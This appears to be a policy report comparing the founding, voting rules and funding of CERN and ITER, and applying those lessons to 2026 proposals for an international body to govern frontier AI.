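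Isidor Rabi, an American and another Nobel laureate, took the next step. He had helped set up Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that several universities shared. In June 1950 he was a member of the US delegation to the general conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in Florence. There he proposed a resolution telling UNESCO to help countries form regional research laboratories. The conference passed it, probably in part because it committed nobody to build or pay for anything.

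UNESCO had staff and offices, and it could now invite governments to a conference, which the physicists could not do themselves. Pierre Auger, the French physicist who ran its science department, gathered a group of consultants, and they recommended building one of the largest accelerators in the world. In 1951 Niels Bohr wanted something more modest, built around existing institutes such as his own in Copenhagen. Many British physicists agreed with him, since Britain already had good accelerators. Chatham House names Bohr among the scientists who lobbied governments for the laboratory, but that is true only of the later stages.

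Governments met in Paris in December 1951 and found a compromise. They would set up a provisional council to plan the machines, and the theoretical work would start in Copenhagen under Bohr. Eleven states signed the agreement in February 1952. Britain did not sign but took part as an observer.

The provisional council existed for more than two and a half years. It formed four groups to work on a large accelerator, a smaller one, the laboratory itself and theory. In the summer of 1952 the designers of the large accelerator visited Brookhaven and learned of a new way to focus the particle beam with magnets, which was expected to give far more energy at about the same cost. The council adopted the method that October and more than doubled its energy target. A treaty that fixed the design in advance would have made that change much harder.

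At the same meeting, the council chose Geneva as the site over offers from Denmark, France and the Netherlands. Geneva was central and already hosted international organisations, and Swiss neutrality suited a laboratory that was supposed to have nothing to do with weapons. Denmark kept the theory group, which stayed in Copenhagen until 1957. Geneva's voters still had to approve the laboratory. Local Communists campaigned against it as a threat to Swiss neutrality, but in June 1953 the voters backed it by more than two to one.

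Twelve states signed the Convention in July 1953, this time including Britain, which became the first to ratify it. The Convention would take effect once seven signatories had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland and would together pay at least three-quarters of the budget. This rule kept one slow parliament from holding up the rest and a handful of small countries from founding an organisation that could not pay for its machines. Workers broke ground outside Geneva in May 1954, four months before the Convention came into force.

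### ITER's design years, 1985 to 2001

Fusion scientists had already tried to start an international project without much political support. The Soviet Union proposed one in 1978, and hundreds of scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Western Europe met in Vienna several times a year to discuss designs for a reactor called INTOR. Energy Encyclopedia's *ITER organisation* attributes INTOR's failure to the lack of a strong political need for such an expensive machine.

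The 1985 Geneva summit created the political need for ITER. Evgenii Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev, helped get fusion onto the agenda, and American scientists lobbied for it on their side. In *The ways and means of ITER* (2021), Anna Åberg, a historian at Chalmers University of Technology, argues that fusion suited the two superpowers because it was prestigious and carried little short-term risk. The main fusion powers had declassified their research in the 1950s, and nobody expected usable results for decades.

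The first formal talks still took 16 months to arrange. The United States did not want the IAEA involved, and the Soviet Union did not want the European Community to take part as a single member. Europe and Japan were also designing large machines of their own and worried that ITER would take the money. Many European scientists suspected that the project was a gesture between the superpowers and would never happen. The four parties met in Vienna in March 1987 at the invitation of the IAEA's director general. The IAEA then gave the project an official home and helped with its administration.

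Åberg explains the next 14 years through *reciprocity*, the principle that each member had to get back roughly what it put in. Any member could leave at any time, so every decision had to look fair to all four. In the first design phase, from 1988 to 1990, each party sent ten people to work together at Garching in Germany and kept paying their salaries. Because the site was European, the three most important chairmanships went to an American, a Russian and a Japanese. The governing council made all its decisions unanimously.

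The members then agreed that the director would divide the work into packages and each member would carry out its share at home. Europe thought it was more efficient for a strong central team to invite bids from companies everywhere and choose the best ones, as it had done for JET, its own large fusion machine, but other members wanted less money to cross their borders. The members valued the packages in credits worth $1,000 each at 1989 prices, so they could compare them without arguing about wages and exchange rates. ITER's present system, in which members mostly contribute parts, closely resembles this arrangement.

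The argument about where to put the central design team shows how far the members would go to keep everyone in the project. Japan offered Naka, Europe offered Garching and the United States offered San Diego. None would withdraw its offer. A task force reported that a single site would be best, and its list of disadvantages of splitting the team was twice as long as its list of advantages. The members chose all three sites anyway and made Moscow the formal seat of the council. They also put a Russian in charge at San Diego, a Frenchman at Naka and an American at Garching, so that nobody ran the team in their own country.

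Splitting the team plausibly helped ITER by keeping it connected to national programmes that might otherwise have treated it as a rival. But it also made the project hard to run. The first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, left in 1994 after conflicts with the council, and later complained that the search for compromise often took priority over the project's needs. The machine also grew as its designers tried to satisfy everyone. Japan wanted to reach industrial energy production quickly, while many American scientists thought smaller experiments should come first.

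The United States left ITER in 1998. Åberg attributes this mainly to American budgets and politics, but adds that the country had the least to gain scientifically. ITER is a tokamak, and in the early 1980s tokamaks made up about 30 per cent of the American fusion programme, compared with around 80 per cent in Japan, Western Europe and the Soviet Union. Japan was in a financial crisis and asked for a three-year delay, and Russia could not pay its share. The remaining members halved the estimated cost and gave up one of their main goals, a fusion reaction that would keep itself going without outside heating. They finished the smaller design in 2001.

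Several people at ITER told Åberg that all these compromises were unavoidable. G. S. Lee, the deputy director general, said that neither option was very good but "the worst is not doing it". They may be right, but they are also defending the organisation they work for. JET had a strong central team and worked well, though its members belonged to one political community and had a common budget. Åberg's evidence does show that ITER's members made the compromises knowingly, because their own task force had told them the disadvantages of splitting the central team.

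### Cadarache against Rokkasho

The main contest, over who would host the machine, began once the design was finished. Canada offered a site in Ontario and later withdrew it. Spain offered Vandellòs, on the Mediterranean coast, and France offered Cadarache, a nuclear research centre in Provence. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the far north of its main island. The European Union chose Cadarache over Vandellòs in November 2003. In return, Spain got the agency that manages the European contribution, in Barcelona, several hundred kilometres from the machine. Bernard Bigot, who ran ITER at the time of Åberg's interviews, thought this might have been a mistake technically, but called it "the only way you could make the project move on".

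The United States rejoined in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, but the members still could not agree on a site. At a meeting near Washington that December, the United States and South Korea supported Japan's site, Rokkasho, while China and Russia supported Europe's, Cadarache. Cadarache is more than 100 kilometres from a harbour and Rokkasho is at risk from earthquakes, but the dispute was more political than technical. France had just opposed the American invasion of Iraq, and many Europeans believed this was why Washington preferred Rokkasho.

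Europe and Japan ended the deadlock by negotiating over what the loser would get. Under the *Broader Approach*, they would jointly pay for fusion research projects in Japan. Japan would also get a larger share of the manufacturing and the staff than its contribution called for, and the right to propose the first director general. According to Energy Encyclopedia, the two sides avoided calling anyone a loser and spoke of a "host country" and a "non-host country". In Moscow in June 2005, the members chose Cadarache.

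ITER's seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006 and began to apply it provisionally so that the staff at Cadarache could get on with their work. Unlike CERN's Convention, the agreement could come into force only when every member had ratified it, which took 11 months.

### What helped, and how long each step took

| Step | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| First high-level proposal | December 1949 | November 1985 |
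| An existing international agency takes it up | June 1950, after 6 months (UNESCO) | March 1987, after 16 months (IAEA) |
| Joint planning starts under a temporary agreement | February 1952, after 20 months | April 1988, after 13 months |
| Members choose the site | October 1952, after 8 months | June 2005, after 17 years |
| Members sign the treaty | July 1953, after 9 months | November 2006, after 17 months |
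| Treaty comes into force | September 1954, after 15 months | October 2007, after 11 months |
| **Total** | **4 years 10 months** | **21 years 11 months** |

Nearly all of the difference arose between the start of joint planning and the choice of a site. ITER's members spent 13 of those 17 years on the design, partly because the machine was harder to build and partly because each member wanted something different from it. The legal work was fairly quick in both cases.

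The strongest reason to join either organisation was that nobody could easily afford the machine alone. The cost kept Japan and Europe in ITER even though both had started designing rival reactors. It mattered less to the United States, which had less interest in this type of reactor and was the member that left. Britain, similarly, had its own accelerators in 1952, so it waited to see whether the European laboratory would succeed.

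In both cases scientists also had a way to reach people who could commit a government. Velikhov could talk to Gorbachev, and the French physicists had Dautry and de Rose. This access got the projects onto official agendas but could not sustain them. INTOR involved many scientists, and the Geneva summit brought together the leaders of both superpowers, but neither was enough to get a machine built.

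Starting work before the treaty was ready helped CERN more than ITER. By the time parliaments voted on the CERN Convention, they could see a site, a design and a staff. Starting early did ITER some harm, because the decisions to split the work and the central team were meant to get a temporary phase going, and versions of them are still in place. A provisional body is useful, but the structure it starts with may last for decades.

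As compensation for losing the CERN site, Copenhagen kept a few theorists for five years. Japan, which lost the ITER site, got research facilities worth hundreds of millions of euros. Compensation rises with what the host gains, and the host of a frontier AI laboratory would gain a lot, including physical control of the chips.

### The 2026 calls for an AI body

The closest AI equivalent of de Broglie's proposal is a joint appeal by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre then began contacting other leaders. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*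 (2026)). He and Stubb published their appeal about two weeks after Hubinger's warning.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. It does not specify who would pay, how members would vote or what would happen to a country that refused inspection.

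Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed the call at its launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By October more than 30 countries had backed it, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the original list, nor were India, Japan or South Korea. Of ITER's seven members, only the European Union was represented.

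CERN's founders could do without the superpowers because they wanted to build something themselves. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold, however, has to know what American and Chinese companies are building. The signatories have some bargaining power. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But the call does not mention using this bargaining power.

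OpenAI has asked for an international body several times, in different forms. In 2023 it suggested that major governments could set up a single project for existing developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, floated a body that could include China and might resemble the IAEA.

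The clearest version came on 8 June, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. That would give it a power over outside work that neither CERN nor ITER has. But they give the proposal only one paragraph in an essay about OpenAI's plans, and they do not explain who would decide to slow development or how that decision would be enforced.

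In July Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). This is more like a bargain that governments could negotiate over, because countries that accepted limits would get access to the technology in return. A country that did not want American leadership would have less reason to join.

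Altman then addressed the Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France convened. His requests were narrower than in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, lists common standards for testing and human oversight, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels between governments and technical experts. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He did not ask for a new organisation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days earlier, likewise proposes a US-led mechanism to connect national and international standards.

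This looks like a partial retreat from June. Two weeks before the speech, Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that international standards should cover when development should slow or stop. Lehane also argued that the United States had to set credible rules at home before it could lead abroad. Starting with standards is easier than founding an organisation, just as starting with a modest UNESCO resolution was in 1950. On 30 November OpenAI published another starting point for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, which says there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

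OpenAI wants the United States to lead, but the US government has declined. The day before Altman's speech, President Trump told the UN that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and said it was far ahead of China and would stay there (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). China called for shared global governance at the Security Council meeting (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). In 2025 it had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as the headquarters, so countries could compete to host a future AI body before it has any members.

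**Britain's Manchester Compact.** On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. As described so far, it is a set of principles and would not create an organisation. All seven members of ITER, including the United States, China and Russia, belong to the G20, so Britain has the advantage of starting with the important countries already in one group. It still has to persuade them, and the G20 normally works by consensus.

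| Proposal | What it would create | Stage reached by early December 2026 | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Possibly an institution for standards and verification | Leaders' statement, open for more signatures | At launch: the US, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea |
| OpenAI's June essay | An organisation that could coordinate a slowdown | A company's proposal | A government to sponsor it |
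| Altman's Security Council address | Shared standards and reporting channels | A speech to governments | Support from the US government |
| Manchester Compact | Common principles | Announced by Britain for 2027 | Every signatory except, presumably, Britain |

None of these has reached the point CERN reached in June 1950, when an international agency was formally instructed to help. The Finnish-Norwegian call comes closest. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). But the main message her ministry reported was that AI development should be human-centred and its benefits more evenly shared, which does not assign anyone a task.

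Voluntary promises have come faster. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn each other about serious incidents. The people who carry out these tests could become something like CERN's study groups, which began work before any treaty existed.

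### A network instead of an institution

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and common standards but doubts that the world needs a single new institution. He points to the internet, where separate organisations handle technical standards, addresses and domain names, and no one runs all of it. After a computer worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, and from 1990 a forum connected them. He would like AI safety and evaluation institutes to develop the same way, with methods similar enough that a test in Nairobi can be compared with one in London.

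A network of evaluators would help governments, which often depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. It would also avoid a long fight over where to put a headquarters. But internet emergency teams share a goal, since nobody benefits from a worm, and they never have to tell a member to stop a profitable project. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet was. The network could also find a dangerous model and still have no power over the company that built it.

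The two ideas are more compatible than his title suggests. CERN also began as a network, with groups working in several countries before it had a laboratory. Evaluation institutes could agree on methods now, and governments could decide later whether to add a treaty organisation. ITER's experience suggests settling early which decisions the central body will eventually make, because national teams are reluctant to give up work once they have it.

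The best argument for starting this way is that time is short. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028, 18 months after the Finnish-Norwegian call, AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Eighteen months after de Broglie's proposal, CERN was still eight months from having even a provisional council. If an AI body took as long as CERN, its founding agreement would come into force in mid-2031. If it took as long as ITER, that would happen in 2048.

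An AI body that only sets standards and inspects might be quicker to establish than CERN or ITER, because it would not have to design a machine. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957, a little over three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. But in that case the proposal came from the US government itself. The fastest step in the history of either CERN or ITER was the founding of CERN's provisional council, which took two months from the opening of the Paris conference to the signatures in Geneva. That speed was possible because the governments that mattered had already agreed to take part.

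## Membership and voting

The governments that found an international body write its admission rules, so they decide who can join later. At both CERN and ITER, a single member can keep a newcomer out. The two bodies' budget rules differ much more. CERN's members can outvote their largest contributor, but any one ITER member can block an increase in the total budget.

### CERN: one vote per state

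The countries that planned CERN in 1952 had a right to join it. Under CERN's Convention, any other state needs the consent of every member to join. A late joiner also makes a special payment towards the machines the others have already built, which reduces the older members' contributions. States therefore gain less by waiting to see whether the laboratory succeeds.

Each member can send two delegates to the Council but has one vote, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), some decisions need more than a simple majority. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote. A new research programme needs two-thirds of all members, currently 17 of 25, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. Members vote on new applicants by secret ballot, so a government can vote against one without revealing it.

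Each member must join at least one basic programme but can stay out of the others. It does not pay for the programmes it stays out of and, in most cases, does not vote on them. A member that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote.

CERN also has associate members, which have no vote and pay less than they would as full members. A country can become an associate only if no full member objects. Associates' representatives can attend the Council's open and restricted sessions but not its closed ones. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* lists ten paying associates for 2026, including Brazil, Ukraine, and the rivals India and Pakistan. India pays 18.9 million Swiss francs, more than 11 of the 25 full members. Associate membership has let CERN work with countries far outside Europe without giving them any control over it.

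### ITER: the consent of all seven

ITER's European member is Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, so all EU countries share one seat. France hosts the machine but is not itself a party to the ITER Agreement. Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, explains that this is why France signed a separate agreement with ITER to have French courts recognise the organisation's legal immunities.

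Each of the seven members can send up to four representatives to the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for the most important decisions, including the total budget for each phase of the project, the division of costs, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On other matters, members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, and each member's number of votes reflects its contribution. Europe, as the host, must also agree to any decision about safety or licensing.

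| Decision | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member | All members | All members |
| Appoint the director-general | Two-thirds of all members | All members |
| Change how members share the costs | Two-thirds of all members | All members |
| Approve the annual budget | Two-thirds of members voting, after a financial test in committee | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
| Expel a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all members | No provision |
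| Most other matters | Simple majority of members voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |

ITER's members have sometimes used side agreements to avoid the need for unanimity. According to the European Commission, the six members other than the United States adopted the final report of the negotiations on the organisation's privileges and immunities. This worked because they could grant the immunities at home whether or not the United States did, but it would not have worked for the budget.

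### The UNAEC and an authority without a veto

The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), which passed by 47 votes to none, gave seats on the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to the eleven members of the Security Council, and to Canada whenever it was not on the Council. The UNAEC had no admission procedure, and membership had little to do with atomic energy. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had supplied most of the uranium for the American bomb project, had no seat until it joined the Security Council in 1947.

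The UNAEC decided by simple majority, and *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) notes that its rules gave the permanent members of the Security Council no veto. But the UNAEC could only make recommendations, and the UN General Assembly made it accountable on security matters to the Security Council, where the permanent members had a veto.

The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) was supposed to have real powers, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment. Under the proposals reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the authority would have reported serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. A grave violation might also have given other countries a right to act in self-defence, so a country that disliked the Council's response could have claimed a legal basis for acting on its own.

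A majority voted for the Baruch Plan in December 1946, and no member voted against it. That was not enough, because the Soviet Union abstained and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

### A budget rise under both rules

Suppose CERN's management asks the members for 5 per cent more in 2026, an increase of about 62 million Swiss francs, and Germany objects. Germany pays the largest share of the contributions, 20.4 per cent, so it would have to pay about 12.6 million of the increase.

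The proposal goes first to the Finance Committee, on which every member sits. Under the committee's terms of reference, set by CERN (2022), a budget has to pass three tests there:

- Two-thirds of the states that vote must support it.
- Its supporters must pay at least 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present, and an abstention counts as a vote against.
- Its supporters must pay at least 51 per cent of all members' contributions.

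The 24 members other than Germany contribute 79.6 per cent of the money. If they all attend and vote for the budget, it passes all three tests, and Germany owes its share of the increase even if it votes against.

Italy pays 9.6 per cent. If it joins Germany in opposing the budget, the supporters represent only 69.9 per cent, and the committee cannot recommend the budget. The Council then has to discuss the proposal and send it back to the management or the committee. If the committee refuses a second time, the Council may vote anyway, and the votes of 23 of the 25 states would be more than enough to pass the budget. The large contributors therefore have no absolute legal protection. However, CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* records that the Council had not in practice contradicted the committee, and calls this desirable. The Council also followed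 the committee's recommendation when it approved the 2026 budget.

Without the financial tests, the 17 members that pay least in 2026 could raise the budget by themselves, although they contribute only 22.7 per cent of it. An earlier CERN draft resolution accordingly called for financial decisions to be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions". The nine members that pay least can still block a budget together, because only 16 states would then be left to support it, one short of the 17 needed.

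A 5 per cent rise in ITER's total budget requires the agreement of all seven members, so India can block it as easily as Europe can.

| Members opposed | Their share of contributions | Result if all the others agree |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: Germany | 20.4% | Passes |
| CERN: Germany and Italy | 30.1% | Committee does not recommend it; Council could still pass it later |
| CERN: the nine that pay least | 5.8% | Fails |
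| ITER: Europe | 45.6% | Fails |
| ITER: India | 9.1% | Fails |

The result at ITER could be different if the rise fell within a range the members had already approved, because it would then be part of the annual budget, which they can settle by weighted vote. The Agreement leaves each member's number of votes and the required majority to the Council's rules. If votes matched construction shares, the other six members would have just over 54 per cent and could outvote Europe under a simple majority. If a two-thirds majority were required, Europe could block the rise alone but India could not.

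### Speed and consent

Equal votes make decisions relatively easy, but they let countries spend other countries' money. Weighted votes protect the largest contributors but give everyone else less reason to accept the result. A unanimity rule protects every member but lets any one of them block a decision.

Unanimity also gets harder as a body grows. If each member has an independent 95 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, seven members will all support it about 70 per cent of the time. With 25 members, the figure falls to 28 per cent. Real governments do better than this because they bargain, but bargaining takes time.

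Some of that bargaining takes place inside a single member, so a body with seven seats can still have to wait for dozens of governments. The ITER Council endorsed a new schedule and cost estimate in 2016. EU ministers did not authorise the European Commission to approve them until April 2018, as Coblentz (2018) reported for ITER in *Europe's vote of confidence*.

CERN's members also prefer to agree before they vote. In June 2010 the Council asked the management to find savings in its five-year plan. By September it had overwhelmingly approved a version that cut contributions by 135 million francs, according to Photonics Media's *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010). Larger commitments take much longer. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the members want to be ready to decide on their next big machine by 2028. They could legally start a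 programme with 17 votes, but the machine would be hard to build if a few large contributors refused to pay for it.

### A small club or a body that includes rivals

CERN began with twelve countries, all in Western Europe except Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The Soviet Union's absence did not harm the physics. Nine formerly communist countries are now members and together pay about 8.5 per cent of contributions. Starting small let the founders agree quickly and admit others once the laboratory was working.

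ITER included Cold War rivals from the start, which brought in money and expertise from both sides but meant that both had to agree on every important decision. The Baruch Plan could not have worked without the Soviet Union. The ten countries that voted for it could have founded an authority by themselves, but they would have restricted only their own work and left the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb, free to continue.

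The right membership for an AI body depends on its job. A laboratory that does safety research can start with any group of countries that has enough money, chips and researchers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that the "bridge powers" outside the American and Chinese blocs could feasibly build frontier models together. Even if they can, their agreement would not limit what American and Chinese companies do. A body that restricts dangerous AI needs the countries where those companies work to join before the restrictions take effect.

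An international AI body may also need the countries that supply the chips, which is a problem neither CERN nor ITER has had to solve. Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips, is not a member of the UN, and China objects when international organisations treat Taiwan as a state. A treaty open only to recognised states could leave it without a seat, as the UNAEC's rules left Belgium.

### MAGIC and the joint laboratory

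Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a body that would need very wide membership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of computation, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations. Its members would forbid such training elsewhere in their territory. They would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that had not signed or were breaking the rules.

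The United States and China could champion the project with an initial group of supporters, but Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible promise that every other country can take part. CERN and ITER don't promise this, since their members can reject any applicant. If MAGIC copied their admission rule, one founding member could exclude a country and then cut off its chip supply because it wasn't a member.

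MAGIC would have two levels of participation. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only a small group of vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems. This is a little like CERN's programmes, in which all members share a common base and some stay out of the rest. But a CERN member that stays out of an accelerator gives up nothing else, while a country that joined MAGIC's ban would give up the right to build its own advanced AI and depend on research that its citizens might not be allowed to see. It would therefore have a strong reason to demand a vote on that research.

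Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for MAGIC. The most important vote would be on whether to build a more capable system. They want MAGIC to match existing models with a provably safe design first, and to stop if it cannot, so someone would have to decide whether the proof is good enough. With equal votes, countries without an AI industry could make that decision for the United States and China. Weighting votes by contribution would probably leave it to those two countries, whose companies have the most to gain from going ahead.

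Unanimity has an advantage for MAGIC that it lacks at ITER, because if MAGIC's members failed to agree, they would keep the systems they had, which is usually the safer result. When ITER's members fail to agree, the project loses time and money. A reasonable rule would make it hard to approve a more powerful model and easy to pause work on one, perhaps at the request of a few members. But a member with a secret project could use its veto to hold the others back. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would reduce this risk, though it would also let members overrule a country with a genuine warning.

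The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has published a design by Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy for a joint international AI laboratory. According to the trade news site PYMNTS, they consider how such a laboratory could work if countries embraced ambitious coordination on AI safety and security. Governments that had already accepted such coordination would find it much easier to agree on seats and votes than the governments of 2026 would.

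### Seats for China and for the companies

The case for giving China a full seat is strongest for a body with powers like MAGIC's. Without China, its ban would not cover some of the leading developers, and China would have a strong reason to build the chips it could no longer buy. The main argument against a seat is that Chinese researchers might use what they learned in a military programme at home. American researchers could do the same, so China would have as much reason to worry about them.

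This risk varies with the kind of work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Torr, Huszár and colleagues, 2025) notes that rivals already cooperate widely in AI research, and argues that the dangers and benefits of working together on safety depend on the area. A method for checking whether a data centre obeys a limit is useful to both sides only if both trust it, so they have good reason to develop it together. A better training method would help whichever side used it first. China could therefore have a full vote on the rules and on verification even if the members kept some laboratories separate. Associate membership on CERN's model would not be enough, because a great power is unlikely to accept limits on its own AI without a vote on them.

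Only states can join CERN, and only states and international organisations can join ITER. Companies take part as suppliers. By 2018, according to Coblentz, the European side of ITER had awarded 900 contracts to 440 companies and research organisations. This arrangement suits a project whose members decide what to build and then buy the parts, but in AI, companies have most of the expertise and know more about the most capable models than any government does.

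A company could also lose much more by supplying an AI laboratory than by supplying ITER. Under the ITER Agreement, members must license any new intellectual property from their work on the project to all other members, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. An AI company's training methods may be its most valuable asset, and it would probably refuse a contract that gave them to governments with AI companies of their own. MAGIC would avoid this problem by recruiting the researchers and banning the companies' most advanced work, but the companies would have good reason to oppose the ban.

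Giving companies votes is possible in principle. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each votes independently. But an AI company with a vote could help decide whether its own model was too dangerous to train. It would be better to give companies a technical committee with the right to be heard, and keep the votes for governments. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because governments could still defend their national companies.

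### Visas and export controls

A country can belong to an international research body and still have its scientists refused entry to the site. Under CERN's Convention, members should make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them, but each may keep its own immigration rules and withhold any information it considers sensitive for its security. The ITER Agreement likewise does not require members to transfer equipment or technology against their own export laws.

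CERN can tolerate these exceptions because it publishes its results, so a scientist who cannot get a visa can at least read them. ITER is more vulnerable to them because a missing part can delay the whole machine. An AI laboratory would be more vulnerable than either. The US government restricts sales of advanced American chips to China, and American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. A laboratory that used such technology might need American permission before its own Chinese staff could work on it.

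The United States could in effect veto a joint laboratory's work by withholding visas or export licences, whatever the treaty said about voting. China could do the same by refusing to let its best researchers travel. The laboratory's members would therefore need to commit in advance to issuing the visas and export licences required for approved work, with narrow exceptions and a quick way to settle disputes. Neither CERN nor ITER has such a commitment, and the United States and China seem unlikely to accept one for technology that both regard as vital to their security.

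## Funding: who pays, and whether in money or in parts

CERN's members contribute money, while ITER's members contribute mostly manufactured parts. A laboratory funded with money can choose its suppliers and change its plans, but governments dislike spending taxes on foreign companies. ITER's members kept most of the work at home, which made it easier for governments to join but also made the project much harder to build.

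### CERN: money, according to income

CERN's *The convention is complete* describes the founders' principle that each country pays according to its means. Under Article VII of CERN's Convention, a member's share depends on its average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. The Council can lower the share of a country with a low income per person and cap what any member pays towards a particular programme. Contributions cover running costs as well as new machines.

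CERN is charging its members 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. Germany owes 252 million (20.4 per cent), Britain 186 million (15.1 per cent), France 160 million (13.0 per cent), Italy 119 million (9.6 per cent) and Spain 86 million (7.0 per cent). These five countries pay almost two-thirds of the total, while Estonia pays about 2 million.

A missing contribution is easier to cover when it is owed in money than in parts, because a missing part, such as a magnet, still has to be built. CERN waived Ukraine's contribution for 2025, and the full members covered the missing 1.03 million francs in proportion to their shares, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

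Members still care about where CERN spends the money. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* gives each country a *return coefficient*, which is its share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of contributions. A country that pays 20 per cent of the budget and wins 15 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.75. For the year from March 2026, CERN classes 18 of its 25 members as "poorly balanced", with a coefficient below 1. They include Germany and Britain, which together pay more than a third of the budget. France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, both have coefficients of at least 1.

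CERN can restrict some competitions to companies from under-represented countries through "limited tendering", for which it lists nine members, including Britain, as eligible. This probably raises prices a little. But CERN still writes the contract and chooses the supplier, so it can hold one company responsible for the result.

An income-based rule can also assign the largest member a bigger contribution than it is willing to pay. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion for CERN's proposed next collider, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. CERN had estimated the total cost at about €16 billion. The Council could cap Germany's share, but the other members would then have to pay more or build something cheaper.

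### ITER: fixed shares, mostly in parts

ITER does not base its members' shares on income. Europe, as host, owes five-elevenths of the construction cost (about 45.5 per cent), and each of the other six members owes one-eleventh (about 9.1 per cent). India therefore owes as much as the United States, whose economy is several times larger. Once the machine is running, Europe will pay 34 per cent of the costs, the United States and Japan 13 per cent each, and the other four members 10 per cent each.

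Each member supplies the nine-tenths that the ITER Organization expects in parts and buildings through a *domestic agency*, which hires companies at home, supervises them and delivers the parts to France. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. France pays a fifth of the European share because the machine is on its territory. According to Fusion for Energy's *Original Budget 2025* (2025), this comes to 9.09 per cent of ITER's construction costs, as much as China owes.

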